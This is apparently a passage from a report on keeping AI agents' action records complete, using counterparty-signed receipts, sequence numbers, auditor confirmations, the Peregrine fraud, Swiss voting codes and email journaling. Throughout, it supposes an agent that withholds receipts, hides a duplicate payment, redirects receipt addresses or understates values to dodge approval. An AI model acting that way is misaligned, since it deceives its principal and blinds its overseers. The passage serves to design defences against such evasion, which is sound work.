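Anyone who holds the token can search the log for its entries, which Figuera treats as a privacy problem. The agent holds the token too, so before writing its report it could count the receipts and see which service signed each one, though it couldn't read them. That would give it some of the advantage of reading its own mailbox.

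Sello needs little storage or computing time. A complete receipt takes 467 bytes. On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and an owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. At about that speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly 32 seconds. Figuera measured this with a simulated log on the same machine, so the figures leave out the time needed to reach a public log. He suggests that services answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt afterwards, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but a service that crashes in between might lose the receipt.

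Figuera acknowledges a "suppression attack", in which an agent calls no participating service and so produces no receipts. The owner can't tell this agent from one that did nothing. He also acknowledges that a service colluding with the operator can sign false receipts. The only defence is that an honest service involved in the same action may not have signed a matching receipt. In a payment to a fraudster, the service signing the receipt could be the fraudster.

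Retrieval can fail as well. The log's operator may leave out entries, the search index may not cover the token's hash, or the owner may search the wrong log. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, may not support searches by token hash without additional software. Figuera lists three remedies. A log could sign a statement that its answer is exhaustive, services could send each receipt to several logs, or the owner could download the whole log and search that copy. A log with a billion receipts would come to about 467 gigabytes, which is feasible for an auditor but impractical for a small firm. The owner would also need to know every token. If an operator obtained a second token containing the operator's own key, the owner would have no hash to search for and couldn't read the receipts anyway.

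The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in May. He saw no reason for a service to issue these receipts without a legal requirement, a link to getting paid, or customers who would pay more for them. A month later, Sello had a Python package that lets a service issue receipts with a few lines of code, but the package's page lists no services that use it.

### Who holds the key in other designs

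Most receipt systems for AI agents keep the signing key on the agent's side. Figuera compares his own protocol, Sello, with seven others and concludes that the called service doesn't sign in any of those seven. That is hard to reconcile with his description of Signet, one of the seven, in which the server the agent calls holds a key and signs its responses. The comparison deserves some caution because he is judging his protocol's rivals.

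In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the language model requests an action and the *runtime*, the program that runs the model, carries it out. The runtime then uses a secret key, which the model cannot read, to tag a receipt. If the model claims to have run a search that never took place, there is no receipt for it. In Gupta's *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a separate local service signs a receipt for every tool the agent uses. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) provides signing keys for verified tool results but no way to sign the model's own prose.

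*InterSAGE* (2026) signs records with the agent's own key, but a protected core program, the kernel, holds that key, and the agent's application has no access to it. The agent can disown a signed action only by claiming that someone compromised the kernel.

These designs protect well against a model that makes things up, but much less well against an operator, who runs the software that holds the key. They also record what happened on the agent's side, whereas a supplier's signature shows that something reached the supplier.

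| Design | Who holds the signing key | Who could still forge a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* | The agent's runtime | The operator |
| Gupta | A local service beside the agent | The operator |
| *InterSAGE* | A kernel that the agent's application can't read | Whoever controls the kernel |
| Figuera | The service that the agent calls | That service, or a thief with its key |

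Payment protocols may spread counterparty signatures sooner than Sello does, because the merchant already takes part in them. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension for services that charge per request. The server signs an offer that fixes the price and terms, then signs a receipt when it delivers. It sends both to the client, which may well be the agent.

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, requires the merchant to sign the contents of the checkout and return a receipt once it accepts or rejects the purchase. Eco, a vendor that has summarised the specification, says the payment processor also sends a signed receipt to the shopping agent, to the company that holds the buyer's payment credentials and sometimes to the payment networks. If so, the agent would not have the only copy. But as of 28 July, Lumar, which rates websites' readiness for AI agents, had found no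 verified production use of AP2 by an outside party.

The firm must also read what the counterparty signed, because an AP2 receipt may record a rejection. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt in his format shows only that a policy permitted an action, not that it took place.

Even an honest acknowledgement can mislead. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested notices that withdraw an agent's permission to act. They cut the link between one receiver and the four gateways that depended on it. The receiver acknowledged and stored every notice, but its gateways never received them, and 112 of the 225 calls in each round went through.

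### Three valid receipts and a withheld fourth

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a demanding standard for agents' records. Once someone has chosen which actions count, such as all messages or all file changes, the record must contain an entry for every one, and nobody may be able to alter or deny an entry undetected. The paper doesn't specify how to achieve this. Signing each receipt separately makes alterations detectable, but it doesn't ensure that every chosen action has a receipt.

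This follows from Zhao's proof about withheld receipts. Lemma 1, the proof's general form, covers any claim that is true in one possible history and false in another with identical records. A rule that never errs can return only "undecidable" in both histories.

Corollary 3 extends this to signed logs. It assumes that, in any history, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record that the rule uses. Signatures on the agent's own entries can then never justify the conclusion that it committed no violations, even if the entries are linked together and an outsider holds a checkpoint of them. The proof starts with a history that has no violations and adds one that the agent leaves out of its log. The signed entries and the checkpoint stay the same, so everything still verifies. The records are identical but the conclusion is now false, so Lemma 1 applies.

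An experiment in *Hearsay*, which Zhao cites, shows the same thing in practice. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that agent software kept about itself. A *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, flagged none of them.

Corollary 3 is about records that the agent's side signs, whereas suppliers signed the firm's three receipts. Lemma 1 still applies to these receipts, because each signature covers the text of a single receipt and nothing in that text depends on whether a fourth exists. The agent can't alter any of the three, but it could leave out a fourth without doing so.

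The lemma means the firm can't be certain there was no fourth payment, but it can still have evidence that one is unlikely. If it somehow obtains a signed receipt for a fourth payment, the agent can hardly dispute it. How much three clean receipts should reassure the firm depends on how often such an agent would hide a fourth.

### When a missing receipt counts against the agent

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which sellers can prove how good their product is but may prefer to keep quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers can fail to hide anything by keeping quiet. Buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so sellers with decent products prove their quality, which makes buyers more suspicious of those who stay silent.

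The same argument applies to receipts. Suppose the firm knows that the agent made a payment and has the signed receipt, but doesn't know how much the agent overpaid. The excess could be 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 euros, all equally likely, and the agent wants the firm to think it small. If the agent shows nothing, the firm might start by assuming the average, 200. But an agent that had overpaid by 0 or 100 would rather show the receipt than have the firm believe that. A withheld receipt would then mean an excess of 200, 300 or 400, with an average of 300, so an agent that had overpaid by 200 would show its receipt too. That would raise the average to 350, and an agent that had overpaid by 300 would also show its receipt. Only an agent that had overpaid by 400 would have nothing to gain by showing it, so the firm can treat a withheld receipt as the worst one.

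This works only if the receipts are signed, because an agent that could forge a receipt would show one for 0. The firm must also know that the receipt exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considers companies that may have nothing to disclose. Investors can't tell a silent company with nothing to disclose from one that is hiding bad news, so some bad news stays hidden.

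Innocent losses have the same effect on receipts. If 2% go missing by accident, only an agent at 400 gains by withholding, and the firm should take silence to mean an overpayment of about 381 euros. If half go missing, agents at 300 and 400 both withhold, and the firm's best estimate after silence is much milder:

(0.5 × 200 + 0.1 × 300 + 0.1 × 400) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 243 euros

The agent that overpaid by 400 now escapes with an estimate 157 euros below the truth. Unreliable delivery therefore protects a dishonest agent even when every receipt that arrives is genuine. (The calculation assumes an agent that cares what the firm thinks and reasons about it as a seller would, which may not describe a language model.)

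If the agent made the three payments it reported, each should have a receipt, so the firm has good reason to ask about any that is missing. But the firm doesn't know whether there was a fourth payment. A dishonest agent that made one can withhold the receipt and look the same as an honest agent that made only three.

The firm can learn more from missing receipts if it arranges for some that it knows must be issued. Figuera sketches a scheme in which certain services would issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent had called them, so a gap would suggest interference. He concedes that an operator could also block these signals, and Sello doesn't yet include them.

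### Sequence numbers and running totals

More simply, a supplier can number its receipts. Suppose all three of the firm's September invoices come from one supplier, for 1,200, 800 and 500 euros, and the agent pays the first one twice. The supplier signs a numbered receipt for each payment and includes in it the total the firm has paid so far.

| Receipt | Date | Payment | Total to date | What the agent does |
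|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 September | €1,200 | €1,200 | Shows it |
| 2 | 9 September | €1,200 (duplicate) | €2,400 | Withholds it |
| 3 | 11 September | €800 | €3,200 | Shows it |
| 4 | 18 September | €500 | €3,700 | Shows it |

The firm sees receipts 1, 3 and 4, so it knows that receipt 2 exists, and the agent can no longer pretend that there was nothing to show. The firm can also work out that 1,200 euros are missing, because the three receipts it holds add up to 2,500 euros and the last one gives a total of 3,700.

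The firm's account must have its own series of receipt numbers. If a shop numbers its orders across all customers, gaps in one firm's receipts are normal and don't show that any are missing. Numbers that the supplier skips by accident cause the same trouble as lost receipts, since the agent can blame any gap on the supplier. An agent that opens a second account in the firm's name also starts a new series at 1.

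Now suppose the agent makes the duplicate payment on 24 September, after the other three. It shows receipts 1, 2 and 3, with totals of 1,200, 2,000 and 2,500 euros. The receipt numbers have no gap and the sums are right, but the agent has withheld receipt 4, the only one that would reveal the duplicate.

Hash chains have the same weakness. In Farley's format, each receipt can contain the hash of the one before, so removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last one doesn't. He points out that the most recent receipt is usually the one somebody would like to hide, and that a verifier that has only the chain should never call the set complete.

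If the firm keeps buying from the supplier, the deception may not last. Suppose the firm authorises a 900-euro payment in October. The receipt is number 5, with a running total of 4,600 euros, so showing it exposes the missing 1,200. If the agent withholds this receipt too, the firm lacks a receipt for a payment it knows about. Each authorised payment therefore lets the firm check the earlier ones, but the next may be weeks away. An agent that expects to be caught could also make its bad payment to a supplier the firm won't use again.

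A closing statement removes the wait. Farley's remedy for a shortened chain is a signed statement giving the number of receipts and the hash of the last one. The firm's supplier could sign a statement on 1 October that it issued four receipts in September, totalling 3,700 euros. Farley warns that whoever can delete the receipts can also delete a statement stored beside them. A statement due on the first of every month is harder to delete unnoticed, though, because the firm expects it. The supplier must send one even after a month without payments. Otherwise, the agent could withhold a statement and claim that there had been no payments.

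The firm could also ask the supplier for a total at any time, even through the agent. The request would contain a random number, and the supplier would sign a reply that repeats the number and gives the account's current count and total. Because of the random number, the agent couldn't pass off an old reply as a new one. If the agent refused to deliver the request, the firm wouldn't receive the reply it was expecting.

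None of this reveals a payment to a stranger. A fraudster who receives 5,000 euros won't send the firm a closing statement, and the firm doesn't know to ask for one. For payments, the firm can close this gap by letting the agent pay from only one bank account. The balance on a bank statement is a running total across every payee, so a statement signed by the bank would show the fourth payment even if the recipient never issued a receipt. Emails and free bookings don't draw on a common balance, so to be sure it had a complete list of them, the firm would need a signed count from every service the agent might have used, including services the firm has never heard of.

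## The case for sending receipts straight to the principal

A signature shows that a receipt is genuine, but the agent can still discard it. The obvious remedy is for the supplier to send the original to an address or device that the principal controls, and to give the agent at most a copy. The receipt travels *out-of-band*, by a route separate from the one the agent uses to act and report. If the agent makes a fourth payment, the receipt reaches the firm's accounts department whether or not the agent mentions it.

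If the agent needs a copy, the firm can forward one. When nothing is urgent, the firm can wait until the agent has filed its report, so that the agent can't tailor the report to match the receipts.

Direct delivery returns the firm to the top row of the earlier table, the case without tampering. This works only if the supplier has the right address and the message really comes from the supplier. In 2012, US regulators found that the head of a brokerage had got around both conditions for years, mostly by renting a post office box.

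### How auditors ask a bank for a balance

Auditors have long faced the same problem as the firm. Suppose a company tells its auditor that it has ten million dollars in the bank and produces a bank statement to prove it. Even if the bank wrote the statement, the company could have changed it before handing it over, so the auditor asks the bank directly.

ISA 505, the international standard for such requests, requires the auditor to control them. The auditor decides whom to ask, sends the request and receives the answer directly. In the United States, *AS 2310* (2023) sets similar rules. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

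The auditor needs to control every step because a dishonest company can falsify the result at any one of them. The company can choose an accomplice to answer, send the letter to a different address, or replace the reply. A firm that has its agent email the suppliers and collect their answers gives the agent all three opportunities.

If a bank mistakenly sends its reply to the company, PCAOB expects the auditor to ask the bank to send it again, directly to the auditor. When an agent forwards an important receipt, the firm could likewise ask the original sender to resend it directly to the firm. PCAOB also lists signs that a reply may not be genuine, such as coming from a different address than the one on the request, not identifying the sender, or containing nothing to show that it answers the auditor's letter.

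Auditors can use an outside service to carry requests and replies electronically, but not if the company under audit can override the service's safeguards, for instance as a part owner. The same objection applies to a "direct" receipt service that the firm buys from the agent's operator. Auditors can't always avoid outside services, though, because some parties answer only through one provider, according to a PCAOB warning quoted in The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication in New York.

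The wording of the question also affects what the auditor can learn. According to the PCAOB, a blank form that asks the bank to fill in the balance may give more reliable evidence than one that states a balance and asks the bank to agree, though fewer banks may answer it. Suppose a supplier received 1,200 euros from the firm twice in September. It could truthfully answer yes to "Did you receive 1,200 euros from us in September?", but it would probably mention both payments if the firm asked, "What did you receive from us in September?"

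Auditors sometimes request a reply only if the other party disagrees with a figure. The PCAOB doesn't accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own, because an auditor who gets no reply can't tell whether the other party checked the figure or ignored the letter. A firm that tells its suppliers to get in touch if anything looks wrong shouldn't treat their silence as sufficient evidence either, especially since an overpaid supplier has less reason than most to write.

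Confirmations can also help show that a list is complete. Zhao notes that auditors test completeness by starting from outside sources and tracing each item into the company's books. The firm would likewise start from the suppliers' answers and look for each payment in the agent's report. Starting from the report would test only the payments the agent included.

This works only for suppliers the firm knows about. The PCAOB partly addresses this problem for banks by saying that an auditor who writes to a bank about cash should consider also asking about other dealings, such as loans and credit lines. The firm could likewise ask its bank whether any other accounts or cards are in the firm's name.

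Auditors have known these rules for decades, but some still break them. In a notice about the new standard, the US Securities and Exchange Commission mentions enforcement actions against auditors who violated the confirmation rules, including the duty to control the process.

### The post office box in Cedar Falls

Peregrine Financial Group, also known as PFGBest, was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. The law required it to keep its customers' money apart from its own, and it had an account for this purpose at U.S. Bank. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, admitted stealing from that account from the early 1990s until July 2012, according to Investment Executive.

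The bank sent all its statements to Wasendorf himself. According to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois website, he changed the figures with a scanner and Photoshop, and replaced the bank's return address with PO Box 706 in Cedar Falls, which he rented. If anyone wrote to the bank at that address to check the figures, the letter would go to Wasendorf.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, mailed its requests to the post office box. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, Roth (2012), NFA's president, told a Senate committee that it used the address because it appeared on what seemed to be a letter from the bank. The address didn't look odd, since banks often used post office boxes to handle the volume of such mail.

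Peregrine's outside auditor made the same mistake. She let Peregrine's staff prepare the request and choose the address. She posted the envelope herself, but it went to Wasendorf's post office box, and he returned the request with a bank employee's forged signature. The federal futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), barred her from practising before it over these failures (CFTC, 2013).

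CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against U.S. Bank, alleged that Wasendorf had also told the bank to discuss the account only with him. A note in the bank's computer system recorded his request that it give no balance confirmations. The bank later agreed to pay $18 million to Peregrine's former customers, according to ABI's *U.S. Bancorp to Pay $18 Million to Customers of Failed Peregrine*.

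NFA did once receive the true balance. The CFTC alleged that in May 2011 a banker entered it, $7.1 million, on an NFA form and returned the form to NFA. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy of the form. He wrote in a balance of $218,650,550 and sent that to NFA too. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update*, a brokerage blog post, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of what appears to be the same episode. In that account, NFA received a reply showing less than $10 million and, a few days later, a fax that appeared to come from the bank and showed more than $200 million. Roth mentioned only the inflated figures to the Senate.

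If these accounts are right, sending the answer directly worked, and NFA had the bank's true answer 14 months before the fraud came to light. But NFA also accepted messages from anyone who claimed to be the bank, and it seems to have believed the later answer. The two answers were more than $200 million apart, so NFA should have called the bank on a number it had looked up itself.

A firm's accounts inbox has the same weakness. The agent can't delete mail from it but, like anyone else, can send mail to it, including a "corrected" receipt in a supplier's name. Direct delivery therefore protects the firm against withheld receipts, but the firm still needs to check a signature or call the supplier to protect itself against forged ones.

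Wasendorf's scheme collapsed when NFA changed how it requested confirmations from the bank. In the summer of 2012 it told Peregrine that it was moving to web-based confirmations, which would presumably bypass his post office box, and that the firm would have to authorise them. Wasendorf gave the authorisation on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day. NFA had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million, whereas Peregrine had reported about $380 million in customer funds, just over half of it at U.S. Bank.

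Accounts of the loss differ because they measure different things. According to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*, the CFTC said in a complaint filed that week that Peregrine had claimed to hold more than $220 million but held about $5.1 million. *Peregrine Financial Group ex-CEO sentenced to 50 years in jail* (2013), a Reuters report in Stabroek News, says Wasendorf admitted taking more than $100 million, while prosecutors put the figure above $215 million. The court ordered him to repay $215.5 million and sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Reuters dates the sentencing to January 31, 2013, and the CFTC dates it to January 23.

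### What a person can check through a computer they can't trust

Even a genuine answer is of limited use if the firm reads it on a screen that the agent controls. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) studied how a person can communicate securely with a distant server when they have to use a computer that an attacker may control. Their main examples are online banking and internet voting. In the firm's case, the supplier is the server and the agent is the computer.

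The paper's model has a person, a server, an untrusted computer and a trusted device. The person has no direct link to the server. The attacker can read and change anything that passes to or from the computer, but not what passes between the other three. The person can send, receive, compare, join and split messages, but can't do cryptography in their head.

Suppose first that the person has only the computer. The supplier sends the message "We received 1,200 euros", and the computer displays it. The computer could have displayed the same words if the supplier had sent nothing, and the person has nothing to compare them with. A digital signature doesn't help, because the person needs a computer to check it, and this one can display "signature valid" beside any text. A firm has the same problem if it checks signed receipts with software that the agent can modify.

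The person needs something that the computer can't alter. A trusted device with its own screen could hold the supplier's public key, check the signature on whatever the computer passes along, and display the text. Another option is a device with its own link to the server, such as a phone that receives messages from the bank, as long as the agent can't get into it. The cheapest option is a secret agreed in advance, such as a printed list of codes that the person can compare by eye.

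Basin and colleagues worked out exactly which arrangements of links and devices make secure communication possible. They gave a protocol for each arrangement that works and proved that none exists for the others. A designer can use the result to reject a scheme that cannot be made secure, without finding a specific attack on it.

The type of device also limits what people can say. With a printed list, they can send only the messages on it. Basin and colleagues separate such channels from ones that can carry any message the sender makes up. A list is good enough for voting in an election but very awkward for writing an email. Receipts fall between the two, because a supplier can print a code for "1,200 euros received" in advance but can't print one for a payment that nobody expects.

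None of this guarantees that a message will arrive. In the paper, a channel is *authentic* if, whenever the recipient learns a message that the channel marks as authentic, the sender had communicated that message earlier:

recipient learns *m* as authentic → sender had already communicated *m*

A channel that never delivers anything meets this definition, since the recipient never learns anything false. To exclude such channels, Basin and colleagues also require that a message can get through in at least one possible run of the protocol. This doesn't ensure that any particular message arrives. The model doesn't guarantee delivery even on links that the attacker can neither read nor change.

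Authenticity therefore assures the firm of occurrence, since every receipt it accepts is real. For completeness, the firm also needs every receipt to arrive. Either the receipts must reach the firm without passing through the agent, or the firm must know which messages to expect so it can notice a missing one.

### Return codes on a Swiss voting card

Internet voting in Switzerland relies on expected messages. Malware on a voter's home computer could change a Yes to a No before sending it. The authorities can't secure everyone's computer, so they let voters check what the voting system received. (The Swiss Federal Chancellery paid for part of Basin and colleagues' research.)

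Before the vote, each voter gets a card by post with a short code printed beside every possible answer. The codes vary from card to card. Suppose one voter's card lists 2741 for Yes and 5830 for No, and she votes Yes on her computer. The voting system sends back the code for the vote it received, and her computer displays it. If she sees 2741, she types in a confirmation code from the card. Her vote doesn't count until she does. The system then replies with a final code, which she checks against the card.

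If the computer changes her vote to No, the system sends back 5830. To fool her, the computer has to display 2741, but it has no access to the card, and a guess at a four-digit code has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being right. If the computer displays nothing, the voter knows something has gone wrong because she is waiting for a code, and she can withhold her confirmation and vote another way.

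The card protects the voter against a false receipt, and also against a missing one, because she knows to expect a receipt. This works only if the computer never learns what is on the card. A voter who photographs the card with an infected phone may give the attacker everything needed to fake the codes. The codes show only that the system received her vote correctly, so other checks have to show that it counted the vote.

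The firm's suppliers could do something similar by each posting the accounts department a card with a different code for every September invoice. A supplier would release a code to the agent only after receiving the full amount. The agent would include the codes in its report, and a bookkeeper would compare them with the cards. An agent that hadn't paid a 1,200-euro invoice would have to guess its code. The bookkeeper wouldn't need any software, and nobody would have to trust the agent's mailbox.

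But the cards would not reveal a fourth payment. If the agent paid a stranger, the firm would have no card for that payment and no reason to expect a code. If the agent paid the same invoice twice, it could report the code once and not mention the second payment. The voter is better off than the firm, which doesn't know how many payments its agent made, because she knows she voted once and the system should accept only one vote from her.

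### Direct routes that a firm can set up

The easiest arrangement is for the firm itself to register its accounts department's address when it opens an account with a supplier. The supplier then sends receipts there, whatever address the agent puts on an order. The agent can still receive verification links and delivery updates at its own address. The supplier has to keep the two addresses separate and prevent the agent's login from being used to change the one for receipts.

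This protects the firm only at suppliers that follow the arrangement, and an agent with something to hide will prefer the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine suppliers in ten use the registered address and the tenth uses whatever address comes with the order, which the firm never sees. The firm starts with its 2% suspicion of a fourth payment and finds no fourth receipt. If such a payment were equally likely to go to any supplier, the firm would miss its receipt with this probability:

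0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118

Its suspicion would fall to about 0.24%. Suppose instead that half of the original 2% is for innocent duplicates, which could go to any supplier, and half is for payments the agent means to hide, which all go to suppliers outside the arrangement. The suspicion then falls only to about 1.1%. Counting the suppliers that have the right address therefore overstates the protection, because a dishonest agent would use the others.

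The agent might also change the address a supplier uses, either by editing the account settings or by writing in the firm's name to say that receipts should go elsewhere. A supplier can guard against this by sending a notice to the old address. It's better if the supplier also waits a few days before making the change, so that the accounts department has time to object. The notice is useless if the agent opened the account, because the old address would then be the agent's own.

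Wasendorf's trick shows that the firm must be just as careful with the addresses it writes to. If it takes a supplier's email address or phone number from a receipt the agent forwarded, its questions may go to the agent instead of the supplier. It should take these details from the signed contract or find them independently.

The firm can also have its bank send a message to the owner's phone whenever money leaves the account the agent uses. Like a signed bank statement, these alerts cover every payee, as long as the agent can pay only from that account. An alert that arrives within minutes may also give the owner time to block the next payment.

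Alerts usually give an amount and a payee, so the owner can see that 1,200 euros went to a supplier but not whether the firm owed it. If the bank sends alerts only for payments above 500 euros, an agent can send 5,000 euros in ten payments of 500 without triggering any. The agent's bank login also mustn't let it switch alerts off or change the phone number. Alerts are also less useful if the owner ignores them or if the phone shares an account with the agent.

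A monthly statement is slower than an alert but harder to evade, because it lists every payment, however small, and the firm knows when to expect it. If an agent started sending a stranger 200 euros a day on 1 September, it would have sent 6,000 euros by the 30 September statement, while an alert would have shown the first payment the same day. The statement must also come directly from the bank, since the bank statements that Peregrine's regulators had were forged by Wasendorf.

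With all of these arrangements, the firm waits for someone else to send it something. It can also check its bank or supplier accounts itself, with a read-only login that the agent can't use. The PCAOB lets an auditor look up a balance directly on the bank's own secure website instead of sending the bank a letter, but a screenshot from the company wouldn't be enough. Roth listed printouts of the daily balance summaries from the bank's website among the records that Peregrine forged.

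After Peregrine, Roth described a proposed rule that would require brokers to give their regulator view-only access to customer accounts, so that NFA could check any balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank. NFA also planned to collect daily balances from the banks and compare them automatically with what the brokers reported, with an immediate alert for any serious difference. This would be a good model for the firm. A small program outside the agent's control could fetch the bank's list of payments each night, compare it with the agent's report, and alert the bookkeeper to any difference.

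The CFTC required similar access for itself. Under the rule as FindLaw reproduces it, a broker had to authorise its bank to give CFTC officials direct read-only access to the accounts without the broker's further consent. The final rule in the Federal Register (2025) abolished this requirement from 21 February 2025. Global Relay's *CFTC amends investor safeguard rules* reports that CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson said the rule had drained the resources of agencies and banks. Somebody has to maintain every login and check what it shows. That is easy enough for a firm with one bank and three suppliers, but a firm with hundreds of suppliers would do better to check its bank account every day and query only the suppliers where something looks wrong.

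| Arrangement | What it stops | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact address that the firm registers | Deleting or filtering that supplier's receipts | Payments to other suppliers; forged mail to the firm |
| Notice of a change to the old address | Quietly redirecting future receipts | Accounts that the agent opened itself |
| Bank alerts to the owner's phone | Hiding a payment from the account, whoever receives it | Payments below the minimum amount; payments from other accounts |
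| Monthly statement from the bank | Hiding small payments as well as large ones | Losses before the statement arrives; payments from other accounts |
| The firm's own read-only login | Passing on a partial or altered version of the record | Accounts that the firm doesn't know about |

The bank's records are the best place to start, but they don't include free bookings or emails. For those, the firm depends on registered addresses, its own logins, and knowing which services its agent uses.

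### Who gets the confirmation in shopping protocols

A firm can agree with its regular suppliers on where receipts go. When an agent buys from a shop the firm has never dealt with, the shopping system largely determines where the receipt goes, and the main protocols send order information to the agent's side first.

Under Google's instructions for the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shop sends order updates to Google, which runs the service where the purchase takes place. OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. In its original version, the shop similarly reported new and changed orders to a webhook that OpenAI ran. AP2 receipts go to the agent too, though the payment processor may also send one to the company that holds the buyer's payment credentials.

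These protocols have good reasons to send order updates to the platform. The buyer asked the agent to shop and expects to follow the order in the same app. The platform's software can also receive the update without letting the language model change it, so a buyer who opens the order page may get an accurate record even if the model has described the purchase wrongly. But the operator runs both the agent and the page, so the buyer still depends on the operator and doesn't control the channel.

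The payment processor's receipt under AP2 is more promising. If the company that holds the payment credentials is the buyer's own bank or wallet provider, the buyer can log in there without going through the agent's operator. That record would show the amount the merchant charged, but perhaps not the items it sold.

Many shops also send a confirmation email to the address entered at checkout. If the platform fills in the buyer's own address from a saved profile, the buyer gets an independent copy with no extra work. If the agent can enter any address, the email may go to the agent's mailbox instead. A firm that uses such a platform should save its accounts email address in the profile and, if the platform allows it, stop the agent from changing that address for individual orders.

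A protocol could enforce this by including the receipt address in the authorisation that the buyer signs before the agent starts shopping, much as Sello puts the owner's encryption key in the agent's pass. The agent would have to show the shop the whole authorisation and couldn't replace the address without invalidating the signature. The shop would then know where to send the receipt even if it had never heard of the buyer, though a dishonest shop could still ignore the address, and the buyer would have to find that payment in its bank records.

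## The case for a copy recorded before the agent can touch it

Direct delivery depends on every supplier using the address the firm gave it, and an agent that wants to hide a payment can pick suppliers that don't. Under the fourth view, suppliers don't have to change anything. They keep sending receipts to whatever mailbox or webhook the agent uses, and the firm routes this traffic through its own systems, which save a copy of each receipt before passing it to the agent. If the agent deletes the receipt for a fourth payment, the firm still has the copy.

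The agent keeps everything it needs for its work, so it can click verification links and notice failed payments. It can also read its receipts before it writes its report, unless the firm holds back the ones that aren't urgent.

Dai and colleagues call a system like the firm's store a *second writer*, because it keeps its own record of the same events outside the agent's control. Zhao proved that signed entries can't show that nothing is missing, but the proof covers only violations that leave every independent record unchanged. A hidden payment would change the second writer's record, as long as the second writer receives the receipt.

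### A channel the agent can neither read nor write

*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that records of an agent's actions should travel through a channel that the agent can't read or write, that is controlled by fixed settings rather than a model's judgement, and that continues across different companies' software. The paper assumes that the agent may be confused or tricked by an attacker, and that in either case it may try to suppress records of what it did. All four authors work for Redpanda, which sells the system the paper describes.

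In their demonstration, AI agents manage investments for several clients. One agent researches the market, another recommends trades, and a third sends orders to a broker. Every request to a language model or an outside tool goes through a gateway that records it, and the record of a trade runs from the first research query to the broker's confirmation. The broker doesn't have to change anything, because its reply comes back through the gateway.

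The paper demonstrates the system but doesn't measure how often it misses something. One of the paper's claims also seems too strong. Orders above a set value wait for a person's approval, and Akidau and colleagues write that an agent can't avoid this by misreporting the value, because the platform makes the comparison after the agent has finished. But the agent supplies the estimate, and they don't explain how the platform would notice one that was too low. A record the agent can't touch may still contain figures the agent made up, so the firm should rely on the amount in the broker's or supplier's confirmation rather than the agent's estimate.

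A firm that saves receipts before forwarding them to the agent doesn't quite meet Redpanda's definition, since the agent sees what the receipts contain. But the firm relies on the saved copies, which the agent can't reach.

### Copying email as it arrives

Some mail systems can already make the copy. Microsoft's *Journaling in Exchange Online* describes how the company's hosted mail service does it. An administrator writes a rule that names an address, such as the agent's. For each message to or from that address, Exchange creates a *journal report* that lists the sender, subject, recipients and message ID, with the original message attached unaltered. Exchange sends the report to a mailbox that must be outside Exchange Online, such as one at an archiving company. The original goes to the agent as usual.

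The agent can then delete or relabel its own copy without affecting the firm's. The attached message is unaltered, so the firm should still be able to check its DKIM signature. The rule also covers outgoing mail, so if the agent emailed a supplier asking it to send receipts elsewhere, the firm would have a copy of the request.

If the agent planted a fake receipt directly in its own mailbox, there would presumably be no journal report, since nobody sent the message. But if the agent emailed itself a fake receipt from an outside account, the archive would hold a copy of it, so journaling doesn't replace the signature check.

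Journaling has gaps that an administrator could easily overlook. According to Microsoft, Exchange doesn't journal a quarantined message until someone releases it. A rule limited to external mail misses outside messages that falsely claim to come from the firm's own domain, so the firm should journal everything sent to the agent. If the archive's address is invalid, the reports wait in a queue while Microsoft contacts the firm. Microsoft disables the rule if the firm hasn't fixed the problem two days later. The firm can name a backup mailbox for reports that the archive rejects, but if both fail at once, those reports are permanently lost.

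Microsoft now recommends *retention* instead where possible. Retention leaves mail where it is, and if someone edits or deletes a message, the system automatically keeps a copy in a folder that most people can't see, as Microsoft explains. For an edited message, that copy is the original version, according to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder*. If the agent changed 2,100 euros to 1,200 in a stored receipt, the firm could recover the true figure.

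The firm has to look for the retained copy, though. Suppose the agent deletes the fourth receipt on 24 September. A bookkeeper who opens the inbox on the 30th sees three receipts and no sign that one is missing. The fourth is in the hidden folder, and searching there requires permissions that even the top administrator doesn't have by default, according to Microsoft's *Explain retention in Exchange Online*. With journaling, the archive contains all four receipts, and a program can count them. This makes journaling better for noticing a problem. Retention is more useful for investigating one, because a receipt's presence in the hidden folder also shows that someone deleted or edited it.

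Neither helps if the agent's mailbox is at another provider. Mail for a Nylas mailbox, for example, never passes through the firm's mail system. The firm could have its own program receive Nylas' notices of new messages and save the text in them. But the program would miss anything Nylas' rules or attachment limits had already removed. It would also have to fetch the text of long messages separately, and the agent could delete them first. It would be safer to give suppliers an address on the firm's own mail system, journal the messages there, and forward them to the agent's mailbox.

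### Storing a webhook event before forwarding it

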